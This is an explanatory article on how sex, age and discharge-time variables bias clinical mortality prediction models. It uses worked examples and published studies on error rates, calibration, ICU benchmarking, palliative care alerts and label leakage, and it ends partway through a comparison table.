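# Sex, age and discharge variables as sources of bias in clinical mortality models, and how audits detect it

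## Mortality prediction models and how their errors are counted

A mortality model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates each patient's probability of dying within a stated period or before leaving hospital. Hospitals use these models to compare intensive care units, to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, and to prompt conversations about care near the end of life. The models' errors can be more common in one group of patients than in another. A model might miss more deaths among women than among men, or overestimate the risk of death for people over 80. Information that staff record around discharge, such as the patient's destination or the final diagnosis codes, can also introduce errors. Hospitals and researchers look for these patterns by running audits, which are planned checks of how a model performs in different groups.

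To build a model, developers take the records of past patients and choose a moment of prediction. Anything recorded by that moment can be an input, such as age, sex, vital signs, blood tests and earlier illnesses. From these inputs the model learns to predict the label, which is the recorded outcome, for example death in hospital. The intensive care model in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicts death before hospital discharge. It makes its prediction 48 hours after a patient enters intensive care and uses only observations from before that point. The base rate, the share of patients who died, was 13.4% in the development data. The 48-hour cut-off guards against leakage, which is the use of information that gives away the outcome and would not exist at the moment of prediction.

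### Counting errors in 1,000 invented patients

A predicted probability can be wrong in more than one way. The table sorts 1,000 invented patients by the risk a model predicted for them. Expected deaths are the number of patients multiplied by the predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Survivors | Flagged at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 12 | 588 | No |
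| 10% | 250 | 25 | 28 | 222 | No |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 60 | 90 | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | 112 | 100 | 900 | 150 patients |

Of 1,000 patients, 100 died, so the base rate is 10%. The model flags any patient whose predicted risk is at or above a threshold, here 20%. It did not flag 40 of the 100 patients who died, so the false negative rate is 40%. It flagged 90 of the 900 who survived, so the false positive rate is 10%. Even with that low rate, 60% of the alarms were false, because 90 of the 150 flagged patients survived. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. A threshold of 5%, for example, would cut the false negative rate to 12% and raise the false positive rate to 35%.

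The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranked a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. The table contains 90,000 pairs of one patient who died and one survivor. Counting ties as half, the model ranks 74,400 of them correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5. Because only the ranking matters, halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged.

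Such halving would make calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed death rates, much worse. In the table, calibration is good for the lowest predicted risks and poor for the highest, where the model predicted that 50% would die and 40% did. Researchers should report calibration more often. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found that, of 75 studies of outcome models for sepsis in intensive care, 64 reported an AUROC and 38 reported calibration.

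Where the threshold belongs depends on how much harm each error does. If a patient's risk is *p*, flagging prevents the harm of a miss with probability *p* and causes the harm of a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*. The two balance at

threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + extra harm of a miss)

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* works through the costs for a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. It assigns a cost of 95 to a missed cancer, 15 to a detected one and 5 to an unneeded operation. Missing a cancer therefore costs 80 more than detecting it, which gives a risk threshold of 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%, ignoring the cost of the scan. No single threshold can apply to all mortality models, because the harms of their errors depend on how the models are used.

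### Comparing intensive care units

Registries compare intensive care units by their actual and expected deaths, without flagging individual patients. The predicted risks usually come from APACHE IV (Acute Physiology, Age, and Chronic Health Evaluation), a logistic regression. Its inputs are physiological measurements from the first 24 hours, existing illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis, according to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018). The registry adds up the predicted risks of a unit's patients to get the expected number of deaths, then divides actual deaths by that number to get the standardised mortality ratio. For the invented patients, the ratio would be 100 ÷ 112, or 0.89, which looks like good care but could just as well result from the model overestimating risk among the sickest.

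Errors in predicted risk affect how a unit's performance is judged. A patient who dies after a predicted risk of death of 2% adds 0.98 to the unit's excess deaths, and a survivor with a predicted risk of 50% subtracts 0.5. Underestimating risk therefore makes sound care look poor, while overestimating it makes the unit look better than it is. Later patients are harmed if poor care goes unnoticed as a result.

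*Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) explains that registries set wide limits before raising a concern because a public label as a high outlier can damage a unit's reputation and lead to people losing their jobs. In Dutch data from 2013 to 2023, only four of 877 yearly unit results lay above the widest limit. Yet even among results well inside the limits, the odds of death for comparable patients were typically 13% higher in the worse of two randomly chosen units. Such differences need a closer look if they persist, but they do not prove bad care.

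Leaving a variable out of a model can also change how intensive care units are rated. APACHE IVa, an updated version of APACHE IV, has no input for orders that limit treatment, such as an order not to resuscitate. Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, examined 136,236 US admissions from 2014 and 2015. The model overpredicted deaths overall (11.8% predicted, 8.9% observed) but underpredicted them among patients receiving comfort care only (39.6% predicted, 74.1% observed). Adding treatment limits to the model moved 38 of 162 units into a different quartile of the ranking, and 13 gained or lost outlier status. Patients with limits on resuscitation were older than those under full treatment (median age 77 versus 63) and more often women (54% versus 45%), so errors tied to these orders will affect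 ages and sexes unevenly.

### Warning of deterioration

On a hospital ward, predictions are useful over a much shorter period. CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in 2020, uses sex, age, laboratory results and vital signs to update each patient's risk score every hour. Its developers evaluated it on an outcome that included transfer to intensive care as well as death. A high score sends an alert to the phones of the doctors and the charge nurse, and the ward's protocol then calls for vital signs to be checked every four hours.

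*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team set the alert threshold. Clinicians recommended two false alerts for each true one, and the developers chose a cut-off at which they expected 40% of alerted patients to deteriorate. Deterioration meant death or a move to intensive care, a step-up unit or palliative care. In the first 19 months of live use, 27% of alerted patients deteriorated, which is nearly three false alerts for each true one. Of the patients who died or went to intensive care, 43.5% never reached the high-risk category.

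A missed case can delay treatment past the hours in which it might have worked. False alarms take up staff time, and frequent ones lead staff to ignore phone alerts. The hospital therefore silences repeat alerts for 48 hours, and since March 2022 it has sent no more than five per patient. Alerts averaged 2.6 a day for about 84 patients, which seems manageable. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports an encouraging 26% reduction, though the figure comes from the organisation that built the system.

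The palliative care team at St. Michael's also gets a daily email listing newly high-risk patients. The same threshold therefore serves two purposes, and errors are not equally serious in both.

### Prompting conversations about the end of life

A conversation about what a patient wants from treatment needs weeks or months of notice. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time* points out that some scores predict death too early to create urgency and others too late for a meaningful discussion.

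*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at nine cancer clinics. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk was 10% or higher, the clinician got a text on the morning of the patient's visit as a reminder to have a serious illness conversation. By the formula given earlier, a 10% threshold is right if missing a death does nine times as much harm as an unneeded conversation.

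The model flagged 2,261 of 20,506 patients as high-risk. By the end of follow-up, 1,417 patients had died, and the model had never flagged 622 of them, a false negative rate of 44%. It flagged about 8% of survivors, which is the false positive rate. Both rates are approximate because they count deaths up to the end of the study rather than up to each patient's 180th day.

The reminders, together with weekly emails comparing clinicians with their peers, raised recorded conversations from 3.4% to 13.5% of visits with high-risk patients and from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits with other patients. The second increase slightly reduces the harm when the model misses a patient. The share of dying patients who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospice enrolment and deaths in hospital did not change detectably.

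A patient whom the model wrongly predicts will survive may die without having told anyone what care they wanted. This matters because, on average, 33% to 38% of patients near the end of life receive treatment that does not benefit them, according to an estimate cited in *The utility of the surprise question*. The same review regards false alarms as fairly harmless, since a patient frail enough to raise concern may benefit from planning even if they survive the period. But a clinician who took a wrong prediction at face value might withhold treatment that would have helped. False alarms might also distress patients, which Manz and colleagues did not measure.

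Few researchers check which patients these errors affect. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies, 51 of them on predicting death or survival. Only eight of the 121 fully addressed equity in model performance.

### The MIMIC and eICU databases

Most studies of mortality models use two public collections of intensive care records. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes 73,181 intensive care stays from 2008 to 2019. Women account for 44% of the stays, and the mean age is 65. Patients died in hospital in 11.6% of stays and within a year in 38.6%, so predicting one-year death instead of in-hospital death more than triples the base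 rate. Data on deaths after discharge come from Massachusetts state records and end one year after a patient's last discharge. *M3* counts 94,458 stays in the current release, and *Development and external validation of an explainable machine learning model* reports that the release runs to 2022.

The eICU database is broader and older, covering 200,859 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, all within a remote monitoring programme run by Philips. To protect privacy, it puts everyone over 89 into one age group, which limits what anyone can learn about the very old.

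The January 2025 systematic review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* counted 572 studies, 344 of which used MIMIC. Of the 329 that predicted short-term mortality, only 41 tested the model on data from elsewhere.

This reliance on one hospital is a problem because hospitals differ in their staff's habits as well as in their patients. Doctors differ in which tests they order and nurses in how often they take readings, and a model can treat these habits as signs of illness. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) reports that data on what staff measured, and when, improved predictions, but less consistently across settings.

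Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, had already measured how much performance shifts between hospitals. They trained models at each of ten eICU hospitals and tested them at the others. AUROC held up tolerably, with a median of 0.80. Calibration did worse, with predictions tending to be too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The study also compared false negative rates between racial groups. The median gap was 9 percentage points, with minority patients worse off in some pairs of hospitals and majority patients worse off in others. AUROC and calibration did not reveal where the gaps were large. This comparison covered race, and gaps by sex and age may or may not shift as much, but a hospital elsewhere should not assume that its gaps match Boston's.

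### When a difference is unfair

People use the word bias for findings that have little in common. A difference in predicted risk means only that the model gives one group higher probabilities on average. If patients over 80 die at twice the rate of younger patients, a well-calibrated model has to give them an average risk about twice as high.

A model's error rates differ when it makes mistakes more often for one group than for another. Suppose the 100 invented deaths were those of 50 women and 50 men, and the model missed 25 of the women and 15 of the men. The false negative rate is then 50% for women and 30% for men. These rates describe the model at one threshold, and the difference between them does not establish whether anyone was wronged.

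Calling a difference between groups unfair requires a judgement about how the model is used and what harm its errors cause. On the Toronto ward, the case for calling this gap unfair would be strong, because the women the model missed could lose timely treatment. If the model were used to rank intensive care units, the gap would not directly deprive any woman of treatment, but if it came from underestimated risk, it would make units that admit many women look worse. In a cancer clinic, the missed women would lose the conversation that a high-risk prediction would have prompted. Singh and colleagues similarly note that a high false negative rate may lead to undertreatment, but that the right definition of fairness depends on the use and on the people it affects. Choosing a definition requires judgement because an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both calibration and error rates between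 groups whose base rates differ.

Meng, Trinh and colleagues reached different conclusions in two versions of the same work. *MIMIC-IF* (2021) called all their mortality models on MIMIC-IV "generally fair", while the journal version, *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (2022), reported unfairness. Both versions found lower AUROC in groups with higher mortality. The analysis may also have changed, since the later version adds a finding that the models relied on racial attributes unequally across subgroups. But an AUROC gap doesn't show whom a hospital would flag or what would happen to them, so it could not have settled whether the models were fair.

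## How sex and age change a patient's predicted risk

Sex and age can change a patient's predicted risk directly, when developers include them in the model, or indirectly, through blood results and other inputs that differ between groups. Uneven testing or treatment affects both the inputs and the deaths in the data used to train the model. If few members of a group have died, the model also has little data for predicting deaths in that group. A hospital whose model misses more deaths among the young than the old, or among women than men, needs to know the cause before deciding what to do.

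### Age and sex as inputs

An invented formula shows the direct effect:

log-odds of death = −3 + 0.04 × (age − 60) + severity

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Severity is a score based on vital signs and blood tests. For a patient with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −3 − 0.6 + 1 = −2.6 at age 45, a risk of about 7%, and −3 + 0.8 + 1 = −1.2 at age 80, a risk of about 23%. With a threshold of 10%, the model flags the 80-year-old but not the 45-year-old, despite their equal severity. It flags a 45-year-old only when severity reaches about 1.4, but an 80-year-old when severity is just above zero.

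Suppose the formula is exactly right, and a hospital admits 1,000 patients of each age at each of three levels of severity.

| | Age 45 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at severity 0 | 2.7% | 9.98% |
| Risk at severity 1 | 6.9% | 23.1% |
| Risk at severity 2 | 16.8% | 45.0% |
| Deaths among 3,000 patients | 264 | 781 |
| Deaths the model missed | 96 | 100 |
| False negative rate | 36% | 13% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 59% |

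The model is perfectly calibrated at both ages, but it misses 36% of deaths at age 45 and 13% at age 80. Younger patients have lower predicted risks, so more of those who die fall below the threshold. Older patients get more false alarms because their predicted risks are higher.

Age has a large effect in real models too. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* (Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted who would die within a year in a population of 5.4 million. It used more than 8,000 variables covering health, medication, income and family, some going back 50 years, and reached an AUROC of 0.944. A model with only age and sex reached 0.897. The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 49.6% of all deaths under the age-and-sex model and 69.5% under the full model.

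Bowers, Drake and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Patient Mortality for Earlier Palliative Care Identification in Medicare Advantage Plans*, ranked the 907 inputs of a model that the US insurer Cigna built for members aged 65 and over. Age and gender ranked highest. The ranking measures how much each input changes the predictions, but doesn't establish that the predictions are accurate for either sex.

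How developers enter age into a model also affects predicted risk. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* (Keryakos, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) presents a points chart based on records from an Egyptian intensive care unit. A patient with sepsis (25 points) and high blood lactate (20 points) scores 45, which puts the risk of death below 10% and calls for only standard monitoring. When the patient turns 65, age adds 20 points, and the new total of 65 puts the risk at 10% to 30% and calls for escalating care.

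A model that applies the same age effect to everyone can also be wrong for both sexes. In *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), the coefficient linking age to risk of death was 0.232 for men and 0.105 for women. A single shared coefficient would fall between these values, so predicted risk would rise too slowly with age for men and too quickly for women.

### Effects through other inputs

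Sex can affect a model's prediction even if it isn't an input. The Egyptian chart doesn't include it. Men made up 62% of the patients who died and 56% of the survivors, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Keryakos and colleagues adjusted for age, organ failure, ventilation and other variables. They suggest that sex acts through organ failure. If so, men still score higher on average, because they more often get the points for failing organs. With only 308 deaths, though, the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect.

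The 2003 GRACE score, which predicts death after a heart attack or unstable angina, has no input for sex either. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* lists its eight inputs, which include age, blood pressure and elevated cardiac enzymes. Doctors now usually measure troponin, a heart muscle protein, instead of the enzymes. Women often have lower troponin levels than men, according to *Sex Differences in Characteristics and Outcomes among Low-Risk Non-ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome*. A woman whose troponin is below the cut-off gets no points for it, so her score may be lower than an equally ill man's.

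A model that uses clotting tests to predict death within 30 days of an injury performed much better for men than for women. *Prognostic value of admission ROTEM in trauma* reports an AUROC of 0.841 for men and 0.588 for women, the latter little better than chance. The clotting results also differed by sex. The median for one measure of clot breakdown was slightly higher in men who survived (1) than in men who died (0), but it was 0 in both groups of women.

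Age may explain part of this gap. The model also did worse in patients aged 65 and over (0.643, against 0.805 in younger patients), and the women may have been older, since their death rate was higher (10.8%, against 6.4% in men).

Other models perform equally well for both sexes, or better for women. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, the performance of a model for seven Toronto-area hospitals varied by age but not by sex. In *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality*, a model for patients with kidney disease had a slightly higher AUROC for women (0.893) than for men (0.854). A hospital therefore can't assume which sex its model will rank less accurately.

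### Uneven measurement and treatment

Mortality models learn from patients whom doctors chose to admit, test and treat, and those choices can differ by sex. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* estimates that women had to be at higher risk of death than men before they entered hospital or intensive care. Hospitals admitted 46% of women and 52% of men, and intensive care units admitted 5.7% of women and 8.0% of men. In intensive care, 13.1% of the women and 12.4% of the men died. The paper mentions insurance and unrecorded illnesses as possible reasons for the difference in admissions, but its analysis can't explain it.

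If women have to be sicker than men to get into intensive care, a model trained only on intensive care patients might attach extra risk to being female. That extra risk would be wrong in a hospital that admits both sexes by the same standard.

Unequal treatment can also change who dies. In women with acute coronary syndrome, atypical symptoms and low troponin lead to missed diagnoses and fewer admissions to coronary care units, according to *Sex Differences in Characteristics and Outcomes among Low-Risk Non-ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome*. *Além do Escore GRACE SCA* notes that women do worse than men after a major heart attack, and that researchers don't know how much of this is due to biology or to unequal treatment. A model could predict the deaths accurately in either case, but if poor care is the cause, the model will overestimate women's risk at a hospital that improves its care.

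The Finnish model ranked risk more accurately among women under 60 than among men of the same age (AUROC 0.822 against 0.769), but older women had no such advantage. Vabalas and colleagues speculate that childbirth is part of the reason, because it brings young women into contact with healthcare and so adds to their records. The young women did have more contact, but it is still a guess that this improved the predictions. Researchers could check by retraining the model without records of pregnancy and birth.

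Sometimes a model's outcome label suits one group badly. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) examines a Swiss intensive care model that warns of circulatory failure, defined partly by low blood pressure. Doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high in neurological patients, and the model caught only 48% of the events in that group. Raising the blood pressure limit for these patients increased the figure to 63%, whereas recalibrating the scores and training separate models had not helped. This example concerns diagnosis rather than sex or age, and death is a much clearer label than circulatory failure. Still, it is a good reason to look for the cause of a gap before trying to correct it.

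### Too few deaths to learn from

Young adults seldom die in hospital, so a model may have few such deaths to learn from. Keryakos and colleagues found that their machine-learning model, with the false positive rate held at 10%, detected 71% of deaths among patients under 50 and 80% among those over 65, which fits this explanation. They put the age gap in error rates at 0.08 and called it small but measurable.

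The finding deserves little weight. The researchers tested the model on 30% of 1,004 patients, a sample with about 92 deaths across three age bands. By the usual formula for a proportion, confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would require about 440 deaths, and the whole study had 308. The data also contain errors, such as an organ failure score of 110 on a scale that ends at 24.

Larger studies show that a small group does not always get worse predictions. Only 35% of the patients in the Swiss data were women, yet the model did slightly worse for men. Hoche and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 men and 1,000 women had the same number of circulatory failures, the model would miss 23 more among the men. The Finnish model performed best for young women, although only 13% of deaths occurred before the age of 65. The records covered the whole country, so even that small share amounted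 to thousands of deaths.

The Finnish researchers also tested whether a scarcity of deaths explained a gap in AUROC by income. Among people over 65, AUROC was 0.824 for those with the smallest pensions and 0.874 for those with the largest. The gap remained when the researchers equalized the number of deaths in each group, matched people for age and sex, or retrained the model without pension data. They couldn't find the cause.

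Too little training data is a more plausible explanation at NYU Langone Health in New York. In *Development, implementation, and prospective validation*, Major and Aphinyanaphongs (2020) trained a model on three hospitals. The Brooklyn hospital had joined the shared records system late, and it supplied 10% of the training admissions but 38% of the test admissions. AUROC was 0.838 there and 0.889 elsewhere, and the model missed a larger share of deaths among women in Brooklyn than among women at the other sites. But Brooklyn's patients also differed in other ways. For instance, dementia was nearly three times as common among them.

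Such gaps are also hard to check when a model flags few patients. The NYU model flagged only 72 of 46,458 patients at its intended threshold, so the researchers had to use a lower one to compare groups.

One possible remedy is to give each group equal weight in the training data. Al Noman and Hashem (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, balanced groups defined by ethnicity, gender and insurance in MIMIC-IV without regard to who had died. They compared this with other ways of reducing bias and found that how well a method appeared to work could depend on whether they measured AUROC, sensitivity or the false positive rate. Balancing the number of patients also doesn't balance the number of deaths, and a mortality model has few deaths to learn from.

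### The Penn palliative care model

Several of these causes may operate at once in a model used at three hospitals in Philadelphia. The model estimates each patient's risk of dying within six months, and a risk of 30% or more prompts a palliative care consultation. Teeple, Chivers and colleagues tested it on 58,464 hospital stays from 2017 in *Evaluating equity in performance* (2023).

In their main result, the false negative rate was 0.049 higher for Black patients than for white patients (43% versus 38%), and the false positive rate was 0.060 lower (10% versus 16%). Black patients were therefore less likely to get a consultation they could have benefited from. AUROC and calibration did not differ consistently between the two groups, so a hospital that checked only those measures would not have noticed the difference in error rates.

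Age may be part of the explanation. It had the second-largest effect of any input, with younger patients getting lower predicted risks. The Black patients were younger than the white patients by 0.32 standard deviations, which is probably five or six years given the spread of ages in the study. In the invented formula, being five and a half years younger lowers the odds of death by about a fifth, enough to move many patients below a threshold.

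The errors by age fit this account because, as in the invented table, lower predicted risks went with more missed deaths and fewer false alarms. Among the youngest quarter of patients, those under 48, the model missed 71% of deaths and wrongly flagged 2% of survivors. Among the oldest quarter, those over 71, it missed 38% of deaths and wrongly flagged 29% of survivors.

The share of deaths the model missed differed less between the sexes. It missed 43% of deaths among women and 41% among men, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers raised the threshold to 50%, it missed 70% among women and 66% among men, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

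Teeple and colleagues are right to call younger age only a "possible mechanism", because a difference in average age doesn't show how much of the racial gap it causes. Researchers would have to compare Black and white patients of the same age to find out. Other inputs may also differ between the groups, and some may be missing more often for Black patients because doctors underdiagnose them.

In a dissertation on the same problem, *MISSINGNESS AND EQUITY OF CLINICAL MODEL PREDICTIVE PERFORMANCE*, Teeple (2023) tried several ways of handling missing laboratory results in a palliative care model. None removed the racial disparities, and adding indicators for which results were missing produced the largest ones. Uneven testing may still contribute to these disparities, since no statistical method can recover the result of a test that nobody ordered.

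Error rates also don't measure how much patients lose when the model misses them. When the hospitals started using the model, palliative care consultations rose by 74% and records of advance care planning by 38%, according to *Recognising dying*. But the doctors in charge accepted only 57% of the consultations it triggered, so being flagged gives a patient a good chance of palliative care but doesn't guarantee it.

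### Models that miss older patients more often

Other models make more errors on older patients than on younger ones. *Development and evaluation of a machine learning prediction model for short-term mortality* covers Swedish emergency patients with diabetes or high blood sugar. Among those aged 70 and over, the predictions missed 14% of deaths within 30 days in both sexes. Among those aged 40 to 69, they missed 8% for men and 2.5% for women, though the figure for women is based on four missed deaths out of 160. The false positive rate was also higher in the older patients, at about 14%, compared with 6% to 9% in the younger group. The choice of threshold can't explain higher rates of both errors, so outcomes must have been harder to predict for the older patients.

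AUROC is often lower within older age bands. In the kidney disease model, it fell from 0.902 at ages 18 to 49 to 0.808 at ages 80 and over. Vabalas and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. People age at different rates, and a frail person can die of something that a stronger one would survive, so the records of those about to die stand out less.

A language model was also more likely to miss deaths among older patients. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, gave Qwen3-32B, a small open model, MIMIC-IV data from patients' first day in intensive care and asked it to predict death in hospital. They compared four prompts without changing the model. The table gives the false negative rates.

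| Prompt | Men | Women | Age 18–59 | Age 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.6% | 22.3% | 14.3% | 32.3% |
| Instruction not to use age, sex or ethnicity | 33.6% | 26.7% | 19.1% | 35.5% |
| The same instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 24.2% | 20.7% | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| With a similar past case | 25.9% | 25.6% | 17.0% | 29.6% |

Telling the model to ignore age and sex increased the share of missed deaths in all four groups. The researchers' method instead gives the model a similar past patient whose outcome it had predicted wrongly, along with the actual outcome. This cut the sex gap from 8.3 percentage points to 0.3, but partly by missing more deaths among women. The age gap shrank only from 18.0 points to 12.6, and younger adults, who had been the better-off group, also did worse than before.

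The improvement itself is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that the prompt with a past case detected 85% of all deaths, so it missed 15%. But the reported miss rates are 25.9% for men and 25.6% for women, and the overall rate must lie between those two. The step-by-step results have a similar problem. The figures for the plain prompt do agree, so the original gaps are better supported than the claim to have closed one of them.

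It is unclear why the model missed so many older patients. The factors it listed as important differed more between age groups than between the sexes, so its predictions may have relied on different factors for old and young patients. But a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Newer models are also far more capable than Qwen3-32B and may have different gaps.

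### Are age and sex legitimate predictors?

Few people dispute that age predicts death. Major and Aphinyanaphongs trained a version of their NYU model without race, ethnicity and likely proxies for them, but kept sex and age. They argue that requiring equal treatment across sex and age groups would be "impractical" when predicting death. Hoche and colleagues add that leaving age or gender out of a medical model can make its predictions worse, which is also an ethical problem.

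The invented formula supports them. If the model ignored age, it would give every patient with a severity of 1 a risk of about 15%, but the true risk is 7% at age 45 and 23% at age 80. Doctors would talk about dying with younger patients who are likely to recover, and a registry would underestimate the expected deaths in units with many older patients.

This is a good reason to keep age in a model, but an audit should still check how errors differ by age. The NYU researchers compared errors by sex but not by age.

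Even a valid predictor can lead a model to miss a larger share of deaths in some groups than in others. With age included, the model misses 36% of deaths among patients aged 45 and 13% among those aged 80. *KAISEN* (2026) points out that a patient the model misses may get more treatment only when it no longer helps, while a false alarm may take up an intensive care bed needlessly.

Ignoring age would almost close the gap. The model would flag every patient with a severity of 1 or 2, and the false negative rates would be 10% at age 45 and 13% at 80. But among the 45-year-olds, it would detect 69 more deaths and raise 931 more false alarms, or more than 13 per additional death. A 10% threshold implies that detecting one death is worth at most nine false alarms, so by that standard the extra alarms aren't justified.

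The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a missed death does the same harm at every age. It might do more harm at 45, because the patient loses more years of life or is more likely to respond to treatment. If it did 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold for 45-year-olds would be just under 7%, and the hospital could adopt it while keeping age in the model. Hoche and colleagues made the opposite judgement about their circulatory failure model. It missed more events in patients under 65, and they accepted this because younger patients were less likely to suffer serious harm from its mistakes. Either view can be reasonable, but a hospital that applies one threshold to everybody is treating a missed death as equally harmful at every age, perhaps without noticing.

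Sex poses a further difficulty because part of its link with death may come from unequal care. Suppose women die more often than equally ill men because doctors treat them later. Including sex in a ward's warning system would then be useful, since it would draw attention to women who need it. But including it in a comparison of intensive care units would be harmful, because the model would predict more deaths among women and a unit that treated women badly would look no worse than average.

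## How discharge information distorts inputs and outcomes

Staff know a patient's age and sex on arrival, but they learn the discharge destination, final diagnosis codes and total length of stay only when the patient leaves or dies, or later. Using these variables to predict death during the same stay is leakage, and a model that does this can look accurate in a study and then fail on a ward. Discharge also affects the outcome label, because a patient who moves to a hospice and dies there two days later counts as a survivor in hospital mortality figures. A group that uses hospices more will therefore appear to have lower mortality.

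### The timeline of one admission

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain and dies days later. The table adds invented dates and a model that makes its prediction 24 hours after arrival.

| Day | Event | Known at the moment of prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patient arrives with abdominal pain; staff record age, sex, earlier illnesses and vital signs | Yes |
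| 1 | First blood results arrive, and the model makes its prediction | Yes |
| 2 | Doctors diagnose appendicitis | No |
| 4 | Patient goes into septic shock | No |
| 6 | Patient's heart stops and the patient dies; the record now shows a six-day stay and the destination "died" | No |
| 20 | Coders finalise the diagnosis codes, which include septic shock and cardiac arrest | No |

A research database may store all discharge information under one admission. The diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV have no times attached, so a developer who uses every available column would give the model the codes for septic shock and cardiac arrest without showing when these events occurred. The model would also receive the discharge destination "died", which is the outcome it is meant to predict.

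Total length of stay also reveals the outcome, though less obviously. *Nonlinear Association of Length of Stay with In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* (Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten, 2026) examined 249,507 US hospital stays from 2017. Patients died in 13.0% of stays of up to one day, 3.5% of stays of four to six days and 7.8% of stays of 22 days or more. Some stays are short because the patient died quickly, and some are long because of complications. A model given the total length of stay can learn this pattern, but the total is not known on day 1. The number of days spent in hospital so far is a legitimate input.

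The choice of observation period can also cause leakage. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* tests predictions on the last 48 hours of each intensive care stay, but ward staff cannot know when those hours have begun. It acknowledges that this task is easier than early warning and that performance over the whole stay was substantially lower. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) warns that comfort care orders, withdrawal of treatment and the final blood results can all reveal a coming death. For intensive care, it treats predictions from the first 48 hours as the safe test.

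### How much leakage inflates performance

Ramadan and colleagues trained three models using only the diagnosis codes from 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. Without vital signs, blood tests or medications, the models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976. In one model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, and a code for palliative care multiplied them by 98. In another, a code for a superficial eye injury was among the most useful inputs. The researchers suggest that doctors take the time to record minor problems when a patient is stable.

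These models were not compared with versions that lacked the late codes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from leakage. An older study, *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* (Deschepper, Waegeman and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to showing this. It used the records of 34,671 patients at Ghent University Hospital, of whom 919 died. AUROC was 0.977 with every code from the stay and 0.948 with only the codes that coders had flagged as present on admission.

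AUROC is a poor measure of leakage when deaths are rare, so this small loss may understate the problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die and a model catches 16 of them. If leaked information cuts its false positive rate from 5% to 1%, AUROC can rise only slightly. But false alarms fall from 49 to 10, and precision, the share of flagged patients who die, rises from 25% to 62%. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall, the share of deaths caught, across all thresholds. In Ghent, this area fell from 0.55 to 0.40 without the later codes.

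*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger contrast in 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions. Late blood tests, length of stay and procedures added 0.07 to AUROC and 0.38 to the precision-recall area. An automatic procedure for choosing inputs picked the leaked variables without being told to. The same pattern appeared in 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, where a small language model that wrote its own prediction code also chose leaked variables. Removing them halved its precision-recall area from 0.28 to 0.14. The model stopped using these variables when the researchers told it to predict at admission.

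The table compares these results with two others.

| Study | Fields left out | AUROC with them | AUROC without | Fall in AUROC | Fall in precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deschepper and colleagues | Codes not flagged as present on admission | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Alkam and colleagues | Length of stay, number of procedures, charges | 0.828 | 0.780 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
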